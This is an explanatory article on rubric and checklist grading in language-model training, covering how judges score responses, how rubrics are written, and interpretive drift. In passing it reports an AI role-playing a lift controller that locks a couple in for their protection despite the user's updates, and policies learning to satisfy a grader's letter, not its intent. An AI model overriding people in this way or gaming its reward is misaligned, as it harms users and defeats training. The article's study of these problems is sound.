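# Rubric and checklist grading in AI training, and whether it fixes how instructions are interpreted

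## From one overall verdict to a list of checks

Rubric grading is a way of training language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. A second model marks each response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the combined marks become the reward in training. A rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions is also a checklist. Developers began using the method widely in 2025 for medical questions, science problems and everyday instructions. An alternative is holistic grading, in which the second model gives one overall score or picks the better of two responses.

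Written criteria are appealing because a person can read and object to them, which is hard to do with a bare 7 out of 10. But they may not keep training faithful to what an instruction's author meant, because a person or, more often, another language model has to interpret the instruction to write them.

### How a judge's score trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces responses, something scores them, and an algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In the classic method, the scores come from a reward model, a separate network that developers fit to human choices between responses. Lambert (2025) describes this method at length in *Reinforcement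 Learning from Human Feedback*. In maths and coding, a program can often do the scoring. For many other tasks, developers now use a capable language model, called the judge (some papers say verifier or grader).

Suppose a landlord asks for "a short, friendly email telling tenants the water is off on Tuesday". The policy writes several emails, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour the better-scoring emails, and the cycle repeats with another prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran this loop with 16 responses per prompt, a policy of about 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest version, used as a baseline, the judge saw only the prompt and the response and returned a single mark from 1 to 10.

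Two update rules come up repeatedly in this research. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores a group of responses and favours those that beat a baseline calculated from the group's own scores (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by sampling two responses to a prompt, scoring both, and labelling the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected".

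Under either rule, the update depends only on the differences between scores, so it reflects which emails the judge rates higher and not how harsh the judge is overall. Say the judge gives two 60-word emails an 8 and two 130-word emails a 6. The average is 7, so the policy moves towards 60 words. A harsher judge that gave 5 and 3 would produce the same update, because the average would drop by the same amount as the scores.

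That opinion depends on how the judge interprets the instruction. The policy has the landlord's words in its prompt, but the score is its only feedback on whether it has complied. If the judge takes "short" to mean three sentences, that is what "short" means in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that their method distils "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the model that supplies the reward. Lambert argues more generally that such a reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, which is why optimising hard against it can go wrong.

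A holistic judge must decide what the instruction requires and check whether the response does it. Viswanathan and colleagues object to the first task, because without a list the judge has to work out for itself which aspects to consider. A rubric shifts most of that task from the judge to the rubric writer, the person or model that produces the items.

### Disagreement, constant error and drift

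Several different troubles go under the name of misinterpretation, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One judge may allow a "short" email 150 words while another stops at 80, so the trained policy depends on which judge the developer picks. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with rubric rewards from five judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores. Judges are therefore not interchangeable even when they use a rubric, but the result does not show how much of the spread comes from reading the words differently, since judges also differ in competence.

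A single judge may be wrong in the same way every time, and repeating the marking will not expose the error. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which one judge re-marked 10 fixed pieces of reasoning 10 times each. Its verdicts on the rubric items agreed with one another at a rate of 0.983. The paper rightly treats this consistency as separate from agreement with human annotators, since a judge that always took "short" to mean "under 80 words" would do just as well on the repeat test.

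Adding more judges helps only so much, because different models share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that one judge had got wrong with high confidence. Of their 252 answers, 218 repeated the error, when about 121 were expected to. The paper considers one possible explanation for such repeated errors: the wording of a criterion may point clearly to one answer, which every model gives, while the human label departs from that wording. If so, the judges applied the criteria as written, and the fault lies in the criteria or the labels.

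Interpretive drift is a separate problem, in which what an instruction counts as requiring moves away from what its author meant from one stage of training to the next. This can happen only if the judge or the list changes, and some methods change them on purpose. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues let the policy grade its own outputs, so each round of training also produces a new judge. They report that the judging improved along with the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared a self-rewarding judge with human choices over four rounds, and on one of its measures agreement went from 63.0% to 64.1%, then 60.2%, then 61.5%. The dip is small and may be noise. Agreement over a mixed test set is also a coarse measure of drift, since a judge could come to read "short" quite differently without changing the total much.

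A change in the grading standard is not always a loss. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that updates the rubric generator and the policy in turn, because criteria that suited the old policy can stop separating the new policy's responses, or can separate them by noise. A standard that changes for that reason might move closer to the intended reading or further from it, and only moving further from it is drift.

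Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use "semantic drift" more broadly. They list three causes: the policy's responses change, the policy learns to satisfy the letter of a criterion, or the evaluator itself changes. They also propose a measure, which is to score one frozen set of responses at the start of training and again at step *t*, and to take

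drift = 1 − correlation(scores at step *t*, scores at the start).

The measure's proposers say nobody has validated it yet, but it is useful for sorting the causes. A judge whose weights and criteria stay fixed will give the frozen responses the same scores at both times, apart from random variation, so its drift is zero however much the policy games it. With a fixed judge, the measure therefore doesn't detect the first two causes. They describe a flaw that was in the judge from the start and matters more as the policy learns to exploit it.

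Their example from Constitutional AI has the same difficulty. Shan and Shao write that under over-training the meaning of "harmlessness" shifted towards refusing every sensitive query. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models became harsh or added comforting boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". But they also describe models trained by their method as "virtually never evasive", which is hard to reconcile with blanket refusal. They had also finished training the reward model before this stage of reinforcement learning began, so the behaviour seems better explained by a fixed flaw in that model, whose effects grew as training continued, than by a shift in meaning.

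### From house rules to a list for every prompt

Asking about one requirement at a time predates the current wave of rubric training. DeepMind's Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from 2022, had 23 rules, including "Do not offer financial advice". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed each human rater one rule, asked the rater to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether Sparrow had broken it. They used the answers to train a model that estimates the probability of a violation for any given rule. Sparrow's reward combined the average of these rule scores with a score based on which replies people preferred. Raters trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

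Two of the researchers' remarks point to problems that arose later. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and some requirements of good behaviour were "ambiguous or under-specified". The researchers also say that they chose representative rules to test the method and did not aim for a complete set.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced human raters with a model for judging harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle at random, showed it to a feedback model, and recorded which response the model favoured. They used 182,831 of these comparisons to train the reward model. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Although the principles were explicit, the grading was still holistic, because the procedure didn't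 specify what wisdom or politeness required for a given prompt and the feedback model had to decide that in every comparison.

The next step was to write a separate checklist for each instruction. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *InFoBench*, a benchmark (a test set for finished models) of 500 instructions broken into 2,250 yes/no questions. A model's score is the share of questions that get a yes. To see whether the breakdown made marking more reliable, they had three experts judge responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then item by item. The experts' agreement on which of two responses was better, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with itemised ones.

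This is good evidence that a shared list reduces disagreement between readers, although the same experts did the itemised marking second, when they already knew the responses. It is not evidence that the list was right, because all three experts worked from the same questions and would have shared any misreading in them.

One of InFoBench's own examples shows that breaking an instruction into questions can leave its vague words undefined. The instruction is to make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. The first two questions ask whether the text is a questionnaire and whether it is for hotel guests. The third asks whether it is "helpful" for writing reviews, so the marker still has to decide what "helpful" means. Qin and colleagues concede that a consensus on the word is difficult to reach, and they had experts write and cross-check a harder set of instructions with clearer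 requirements.

Having experts write checklists does not scale to training data. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, a language model extracts the checklist from the instruction. In 2025 several groups began to train on lists that models had written. Gunjal and colleagues generated 7 to 20 items per prompt for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and used a judge's scores on those items as the reward. Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), dates the shift from rubrics as evaluation tools to rubrics as reward signals to 2025–2026. That describes the trend fairly, though Sparrow's rules had contributed to a reward three years earlier. The newer element was a separate list for every prompt, which produced far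 more lists than anyone is likely to read.

### One email, two rubrics

Two rubric writers could turn the instruction for the landlord's email into different checks. Both might include an item for friendliness and one for the water being off on Tuesday. For "short", Rubric A might have "under 100 words" and Rubric B "contains nothing a tenant does not need".

The policy writes a friendly 130-word email with the hours of the cut, a suggestion to fill a kettle and a bucket beforehand, a warning that the taps may run brown for a minute afterwards, and a number to call. Two judges can mark it accurately and disagree, because one using rubric A counts the words and fails it, while one using rubric B can find a use for every line and pass it. An 80-word email, half of it about the landlord's holiday, would pass rubric A and fail rubric B.

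Checklist grading can produce two kinds of error. Item-sampling error is the difference between the items on the list and what the task required. Rating error is the difference between the judge's mark on an item and the correct mark for that item as written. If the landlord meant "don't ramble", rubric A has an item-sampling error, and a better judge won't remove it. If the judge miscounts the email's 130 words as 95 and passes it under rubric A, that is a rating error.

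For a single response, let *T* be the verdict under the intended reading, *C* the correct verdict under the rubric as written, and *J* the verdict the judge actually gives. Then

*J* − *T* = (*C* − *T*) + (*J* − *C*).

The first bracket is the effect of item-sampling error, and the second is the effect of rating error. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. For the landlord who wanted no rambling, the miscounted email has *T* = 1, *C* = 0 and *J* = 1, so the brackets are −1 and +1, which cancel. The email gets the verdict the landlord would have wanted despite two errors, and neither error is visible in the final score.

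Researchers do not always separate ambiguous criteria from a judge's imperfect execution of them. Shen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), combine both into one error term. This is reasonable for bounding the chance of a wrong overall verdict, which is their purpose, but the term cannot be used to locate a misreading. Chen and colleagues come closer to separating the two by asking whether rubrics are well constructed and, separately, whether judges execute them faithfully.

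Under holistic grading there is no list, so the instruction itself is in effect the only item, and any misreading of "short" counts as rating error. Rubric A nearly abolishes rating error on that point, since a few lines of code can count words. It also holds the standard still: "under 100 words" will mean the same at the end of training as at the start. But if 100 words was never what the landlord had in mind, the policy now learns the wrong standard very reliably. Rubric B stays closer to a natural sense of the request, at the price of leaving the judge to decide what a tenant needs, which is again a matter of reading. (The landlord may never have chosen between the two senses. In that case either rubric settles something the instruction had left open.)

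Itemising therefore might remove misreading, or it might only move it, from the judge's marks to the items on the list.

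## Writing a checklist for a single instruction

A rubric writer turns an instruction into questions that a judge can answer. The published methods differ mainly in what else the writer sees, which may be nothing, a few attempted responses, or an expert's finished answer. Some developers pay experts to write the questions instead of using a model.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), sets the standard that a response should be acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every checklist item. To meet that standard, the list has to be comprehensive, covering most of what matters about a response, and natural, meaning that the instruction entails each item. Viswanathan and colleagues also want items to be objective, so that a judge or a program can check them easily, and atomic, so that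 each tests one thing. They cite evidence that rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. Narrow, plain questions help because they give a judge fewer chances to pass something it shouldn't.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, has similar requirements. People correct its checklists so that every item comes from the text provided, no constraint is omitted or invented, and each item covers a single point and makes sense on its own.

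### Asking a model for the list

In direct extraction, a language model is given only the instruction and writes yes/no questions from it. For the landlord's email, the questions might be whether the text is an email to tenants, gives Tuesday as the day, is friendly and is short. Viswanathan and colleagues worry that such lists merely repeat the instruction. This list does repeat it, and the judge still has to decide what "short" means.

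Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, used direct extraction to train a model of about 7 billion parameters, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the rubrics. They asked it for an exhaustive list but told it to leave out anything not "absolutely essential", even if it would improve the response. Most lists had five to eight items. The rubric writer's main choice is what to count as essential, and it can produce too many items or too few. For a request for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", they class "Is the response engaging?" as spurious, and a single question covering both Paris and the number of bullet points as under-decomposed.

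They also measured how much imperfect lists reduce performance. Their training prompts contain constraints such as length limits and forbidden words, which the dataset records, so the judge could use either a generated list or the recorded constraints. They tested the trained policies on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with the same kinds of constraints, which a program can check. The policy scored 73.9% before training. When the larger of two judges graded the training responses, the policy scored 81.0% after training with lists the untrained policy had written, 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's lists and 86.6% with the recorded constraints. Training with the recorded constraints and an exact program instead of the judge gave 87.2%.

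Better items therefore recovered 2.6 points, and perfect marking only another 0.6. With the smaller judge, the figures were 3.5 and 1.3. The gain from better items is surprising for instructions with so few vague words, and it probably overstates how badly DeepSeek-R1 misinterpreted them. Its checklists presumably also covered content, such as whether the bullet points were about Paris. IFEval gives no credit for content, and the recorded constraints rewarded only what IFEval tests.

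### Listing the ways a response could fail

The preferred method for writing a checklist in RLCF is candidate-based extraction. Viswanathan and colleagues treat a requirement as any aspect of an instruction that makes a response fail if it is missing. They had four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to each instruction, so that the responses varied in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family then wrote a checklist of the possible failures and gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

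*RubricCraft* (2026) uses an invented example to show how comparing attempted responses can reveal a missing checklist item. A user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. Three items seem to cover the request: the column exists, the sums are right, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt puts a formula in each row, and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Both get full marks, although only the formulas will update when someone edits the sales figures. Without seeing the two attempts side by side, it is hard to notice that the checklist needs an item requiring formulas. But the user never mentioned formulas, so whoever adds that item is making a guess, though a good one in this case, about what the user will do with the spreadsheet.

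Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods by generating both kinds of checklist for InFoBench's 500 instructions. GPT-4o graded all the checklists blind, and the researchers graded those for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

| Grader and kind of list | Comprehensive | Atomic | Objective | Natural | Preferred overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, direct | 74.0 | 68.0 | 88.5 | 94.9 | 38.0 |
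| By hand, candidate-based | 82.0 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 69.2 | 98.6 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o, candidate-based | 64.8 | 99.0 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 51.2 |

The paper describes the two sets of grades as consistent in direction, but they disagree about which method produces more comprehensive lists. Candidate-based lists lead by eight points in the hand grading, which covered 50 instructions and was done by the people who designed that method. This is weak evidence that candidate responses make a list more complete. The large gap in atomicity also appears only in the hand grading. Both sets favour candidate-based lists overall but rate direct lists slightly more natural, as one would expect if seeing responses leads a writer to add things the instruction doesn't imply.

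The researchers then trained the same policy on each kind of list. On FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints level by level, the policy met every constraint 71.4% of the time before training, 75.3% after training on candidate-based lists, and 72.8% after training on direct ones. On IFEval's strict per-prompt measure, its score went from 72.5% to 72.6% with candidate-based lists but fell to 69.5% with direct ones. On InFoBench, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1% with candidate-based lists and 84.3% with direct ones.

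Viswanathan and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that training may depend on detailed, objective items. The second is that the policy had already been through post-training and may have had little left to learn from a restatement of its prompt, so the candidate-based lists gave it more new information. If the second is right, better training results don't indicate a more faithful reading of the instruction, because some of what the policy learned came from outside the instruction.

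*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) found no advantage for candidate-based lists. The study generated both kinds of list for the prompts behind 100 pairs of responses, each with a known preferred response. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs with direct lists and in 70 with candidate-based ones, a difference that could easily be chance. However, this tested how well the lists rank responses, and a method that ranks better isn't always more useful for training. In RLCF's own results, checklist scores were worse at ranking than two specialised reward models but generally more useful for training.

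In one of RLCF's sample checklists, the writer added four requirements the user hadn't mentioned. The user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. The first item is whether the text explains this. The other four are whether it flows logically, covers multiple effects, contains nothing irrelevant and is concise. Most people would want most of these, but someone preparing a full briefing might not want a concise answer, and the conciseness item carries three-quarters as much weight as the one for answering the question.

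Every RLCF checklist also includes an item that comes from neither the instruction nor the responses. In early experiments the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a fixed question, with the maximum weight, about whether the response avoids excessive or off-topic information and whether its tone suits the context. This combines two questions, which breaks their own rule that each item be atomic. For the landlord's email, the item in effect adds a second interpretation of "short" that doesn't depend on what the landlord wrote.

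Comparing responses can also make an unnecessary item look essential. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose answer is 29, the only option not divisible by 3. A proposed item requires two separate reasoning steps. Editing a two-step response to fail this item removes the whole justification, which makes the response worse, so the item seems to matter. But another response gives the reason in one step, and splitting that step in two doesn't improve it. A writer who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that a response needs two steps, when it only needs to give a reason.

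### Working back from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) each question with a reference answer and had it write the rubric. For each item, the model wrote a title, a one-sentence description and a weight. It labelled an item Essential if a response without it would be invalid, Important if it strongly affected quality, Optional if it was nice to have, and Pitfall if it concerned a common mistake. The researchers allowed up to 20 items per question, but the average was 7.5. Each item had to be self-contained, so that a reader without expert knowledge could mark it.

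A reference answer can supply facts that the rubric writer doesn't know. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9%, against 32.0% for rubrics written without one. Clinicians had also vetted the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from learning what this group of doctors looks for.

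In one of the paper's medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a full requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, a unit of chemical amount, then recommends a cautious partial dose of about 150 mEq without deriving that figure. The rubric still includes a recommendation of about 150 mEq as an Essential item, which carries the highest weight. A response that made a good case for a different cautious dose would fail that item.

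When the reference answer gives little detail, the rubric writer supplies the rest. One chemistry reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, yet its rubric has seven items. One item requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" could modify solubility. The writer copied the word, presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", from the question, so the judge has to work out what a good explanation of immulcifiers would contain.

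A reference answer can tie a checklist to one solution, so Gunjal and colleagues told the checklist writer to use it only as guidance. The prompt in *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark built on checklists, asks for items that apply to any response, but also for very specific items naming facts or conclusions found in the reference answer. A writer often can't do both. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for generating and refining rubrics, tested a method in which one model compares a response with an expert's answer and another turns the flaws found into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risks penalising other correct responses.

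Chen and colleagues regard this as a limit of the method, arguing that when many outputs are valid, the writer has no basis for deciding what a response must contain. They suggest listing errors instead, because there are fewer possible errors than valid responses. This is plausible for the water email, where a wrong day or a rude tone is easy to name. But when Gunjal and colleagues removed the Pitfall items from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2%, the same as with them. Their explanation is that a model has difficulty anticipating the mistakes that matter.

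The wording of the items may also have been at fault. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer to start Pitfall items with phrases such as "Does not mention", and the bicarbonate rubric includes an item about not mentioning the risks of rapid correction. Elsewhere they say they phrase Pitfall items so that satisfying them is good. A judge that applied both the item and this convention literally would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

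### Paying experts to write the items

Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, went back to human writers because, they argue, model-written rubrics tend to miss what a user wants. They work at Surge AI, which sells human-written training data and so has a commercial interest in that claim. Their dataset, ComplexConstraints, has about 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 checklist items each. An expert drafts a prompt and a reference response, the items are written against that response, a second expert reviews them, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. GPT-5.1, the best of the six models tested, satisfied every item on only 16.55% of the prompts.

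Mehta and colleagues set out five principles for writing checklist items. The first limits atomicity by splitting a task only as far as the smallest unit that still means something. If a prompt asks for the notes of a C7 chord (C, E, G and B flat), the whole chord is one item. With one item per note, a response of C, E, G and B would score 75%, although it names a different chord.

Checklist items should also reflect the user's intent. Before writing any items, the expert reads several model responses and puts the user's aim into their own words. If someone wants classes to improve their Spanish and mentions reading economics articles in Spanish, the items should reward advanced courses or economics reading, not basic vocabulary lists. These items go beyond the literal request, but the prompt contains evidence for them, while nothing in the landlord's message supports "Under 100 words."

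The experts also sort items into three categories. Primary Intent items are things the user would expect. Extra Credit items are welcome additions that the user didn't request, and Dodged Bullet items check that the response doesn't repeat a likely misconception. The reward is

*r* = (share of Primary Intent items satisfied) + α × (share of Extra Credit items satisfied) − β × (share of Dodged Bullet items violated),

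where α and β set the size of the bonus and the penalty. Mehta and colleagues say that missing an Extra Credit item carries no penalty. That is true of the score, but it need not be true of the training. Under GRPO, a response that earns no bonus falls behind those in its group that do.

A fourth principle is to test each item on the judge. The expert marks a response and compares the mark with the judge's. If the marks differ, the expert rewords the item, then alters the response so that the correct mark changes and checks that the judge's mark changes too. When an item said that a poem should avoid alliteration, one judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert fixed this by specifying repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. This procedure reduces rating error while leaving the interpretation to the expert, who decides which mark is correct. It works best when the expert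 knows what the prompt meant, as these experts did because they wrote the prompts themselves. Nobody writing items for RLCF's 130,000 logged instructions could have known that much about each one.

The last principle applies to tasks in which a model uses tools to do office work. Checklist items should follow the real workflow and check whether the work is complete, factually correct, within the business's rules and in the required format.

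Mehta and colleagues trained models on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On held-out prompts, the share of items satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 73.9% to 86.1% for a 235-billion-parameter model. The rubrics in that test came from the same pool of experts, so the gains could partly reflect those experts' habits. AdvancedIF, a Meta benchmark with rubrics written by other people, is a better check. The smaller model's score on it rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, and the larger model's from 52.4% to 55.3%. The smaller model improved most at following standing instructions from a system prompt, although its training data contained only single exchanges.

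The paper also reports results from CoreCraft, a simulated company with rubric-graded office tasks. After one pass of training on it, the model GLM 4.6 went from 25.4% to 36.8% on held-out tasks and gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks.

These results show that expert-written rubrics can train a model well from little data, but they don't show that experts write better training rubrics than models do, because Mehta and colleagues did not train on model-written rubrics for the same prompts. Mehta and colleagues compare the smaller model's 8.5-point gain on AdvancedIF with a 6.7-point gain for RIFL, which used model-written rubrics, but they call the comparison only suggestive because the models and training differed. Each result for ComplexConstraints also comes from a single run, and it is still unclear which of the principles matter.

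### Objective items and faithful items

An objective checklist item about the length of the landlord's email needs a number, and the landlord didn't give one. A model working from the instruction alone might choose 100 words. A writer who had seen four candidate emails of 90 to 140 words might set the limit in that range, and one with a 60-word reference answer might set it lower. In each case the limit depends more on what the writer happened to see than on what the landlord wanted.

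*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists "false precision" among the faults to look for in rubrics. An item has this fault if it imposes an exact requirement that the user didn't ask for when several reasonable alternatives would satisfy the prompt. For a word like "short", a writer can't satisfy both this standard and RLCF's. "Under 100 words" fails the first, and "Is the text concise?" fails RLCF's because it is natural but not objective, although RLCF's own writer produced that question for the dyspraxia prompt.

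Viswanathan and colleagues have a reason to favor objective items, since false positives can do so much damage in training. But objectivity only reduces mistakes in marking an item. A word limit makes a judge less likely to pass an overlong email. The judge can still mark that item correctly and pass the 80-word email with the holiday news, which for the landlord is also a false positive. Mehta and colleagues make a similar complaint about IFEval, where incoherent nonsense can pass as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

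Comprehensiveness conflicts with entailment in a similar way. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* offers a model rubric for the prompt "Write Python code to parse CSV". The rubric rightly leaves the choice of software library open, but it gives two of its ten points for a usage example that the prompt doesn't request. Dash and colleagues prioritized the instruction by admitting only essential items. Gunjal and colleagues tried something similar, and their policy scored 34.9% on HealthBench when trained on Essential items alone, compared with 37.2% when trained on the full rubrics. So keeping close to what the user strictly needs can lower performance, at least on a test whose criteria reward thorough answers.

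A writer can reduce the conflict over "short" by using two items: a generous limit of, say, 250 words, and a question about whether a tenant needs everything in the email. Few people would call a 300-word notice about the water short, so the limit is unlikely to exclude anything the landlord had in mind. But a 60-word email and a 200-word one both meet the limit, so the judge still has to decide which is closer to what the landlord meant.

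## Turning a broad principle into checkable items

The landlord's request at least specifies the subject, the readers and the day. A principle such as "minimise long-term risks for humanity" specifies far less, because it has to cover every conversation a chatbot might have. Anyone turning it into checklist items must decide whether it applies to a request for a cake recipe, and which answer carries the lower risk when a user asks about nuclear power.

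A model that has to make such decisions by itself can make strange ones. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift controller bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. When the user mentioned a deadly virus in the city, the model shut a couple in the lift to protect them. It kept the doors closed even after the user said that 16 hours had passed.

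### How far judges disagree about a principle

He and colleagues then measured how often judges disagree about principles a company has used. They took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The five judges were openly available language models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. Each judge read a response from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and answered yes or no to whether it complied with a given principle.

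Anthropic had written the principles for choosing between two responses, so the researchers first reworded them as requirements for a single response. An instruction to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom" became a rule that the response must support and encourage freedom. Any checklist needs this step, and it changes what the principle requires. The original wording doesn't help a judge choose between two cake recipes that don't mention freedom, but the new wording requires the judge to decide whether a cake recipe encourages freedom.

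The measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answer yes, the entropy in bits is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy of the judges' votes is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. A single dissenter therefore raises the score most of the way to its maximum.

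For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about the principle that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and to protection against discrimination. The average entropy for that principle was 0.81, so 3–2 splits must have been somewhat more common than 4–1 splits.

Much of this disagreement is probably about whether the principle applies. An answer to a spreadsheet question seldom recognises a right to equality. One judge fails it for the omission, and another passes it because nothing in it violates equality. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle is relevant to the conversation. The figures may overstate how often these principles would mislead a judge that only had to compare two responses, but they are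 a good reason to be cautious about using the principles as yes/no items.

The judges also had default ways of reading principles. The researchers compared each judge's ordinary verdicts with those it gave when told to read a principle narrowly, by its plain words, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five judges' ordinary verdicts leaned towards the broad reading on average, though for a few principles most judges leaned towards the narrow one. So a judge given a principle without guidance on how to read it applies a default reading that the developer hasn't chosen.

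### Prescribing a way of reading

He and his colleagues based their first remedy on canons, the conventions American judges rely on to read statutes. They turned twelve of these into instructions for a language model. "Narrow" is an instruction to go by ordinary meaning and not guess at a purpose. "Broad" is an instruction to consider what a reasonable designer of the principle would have wanted to achieve. "Negative Implication" is an instruction to assume that the author deliberately left out whatever a list omits.

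They gave all five judges the same strategy and repeated the marking on 5,000 conversations, using the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. On the equality principle, the Negative Implication strategy cut average entropy from 0.81 to 0.55. On a principle about minimising assumptions about the user, the Broad strategy cut it from 0.59 to 0.40. These reductions are useful, but considerable disagreement remained, and the best strategy differed from one principle to the next. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only one of the twelve strategies resolved more disagreement than it introduced into conversations where the judges had previously agreed.

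A developer who picks the strategy that produces the most agreement may be picking the wrong reading. One principle requires a response to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control". Negative Implication reduced entropy on this principle from 0.64 to 0.43, while it was 0.66 under Broad. Selecting for agreement here would mean rejecting Broad, the strategy that tells the judge to look for what the author wanted.

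### Rewriting the principle

The second remedy changes the wording while keeping the same judge. A small Qwen model proposed new wordings, and a larger Qwen model judged conversations under each wording once with each of twelve strategies. Entropy here measures disagreement among one model's twelve judgments, whereas earlier it measured disagreement among five models.

He and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the small model saw three contentious conversations and proposed ten wordings. They kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the second, they trained the small model with GRPO, using the reward

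*r* = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance),

where edit distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the text has changed. The second term keeps the new principle close to the old one in spelling. Nothing in the reward measures whether it still means the same.

The researchers worked on the five principles with the most disagreement among the twelve readings and selected these revisions:

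| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and related rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
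| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of twelve readings differs from the other eleven, the entropy is 0.41 bits. The original principle about threats to humanity therefore produced as much disagreement as if one reading had differed in every conversation, and the revised principle as much as if this had happened in about one conversation in twelve.

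That is a large drop, but it occurred within one model, and disagreement within one model is a poor guide to disagreement between models. The equality principle divided the five judges more than any other, yet the twelve readings barely differed on it, with an entropy of only 0.03. The torture principle was among the most contentious for the twelve readings, but the five judges were unanimous about it in 76% of conversations. A developer who used this procedure to find principles that needed repair would have missed the equality principle. The results also don't show whether five different models would agree about the new wordings.

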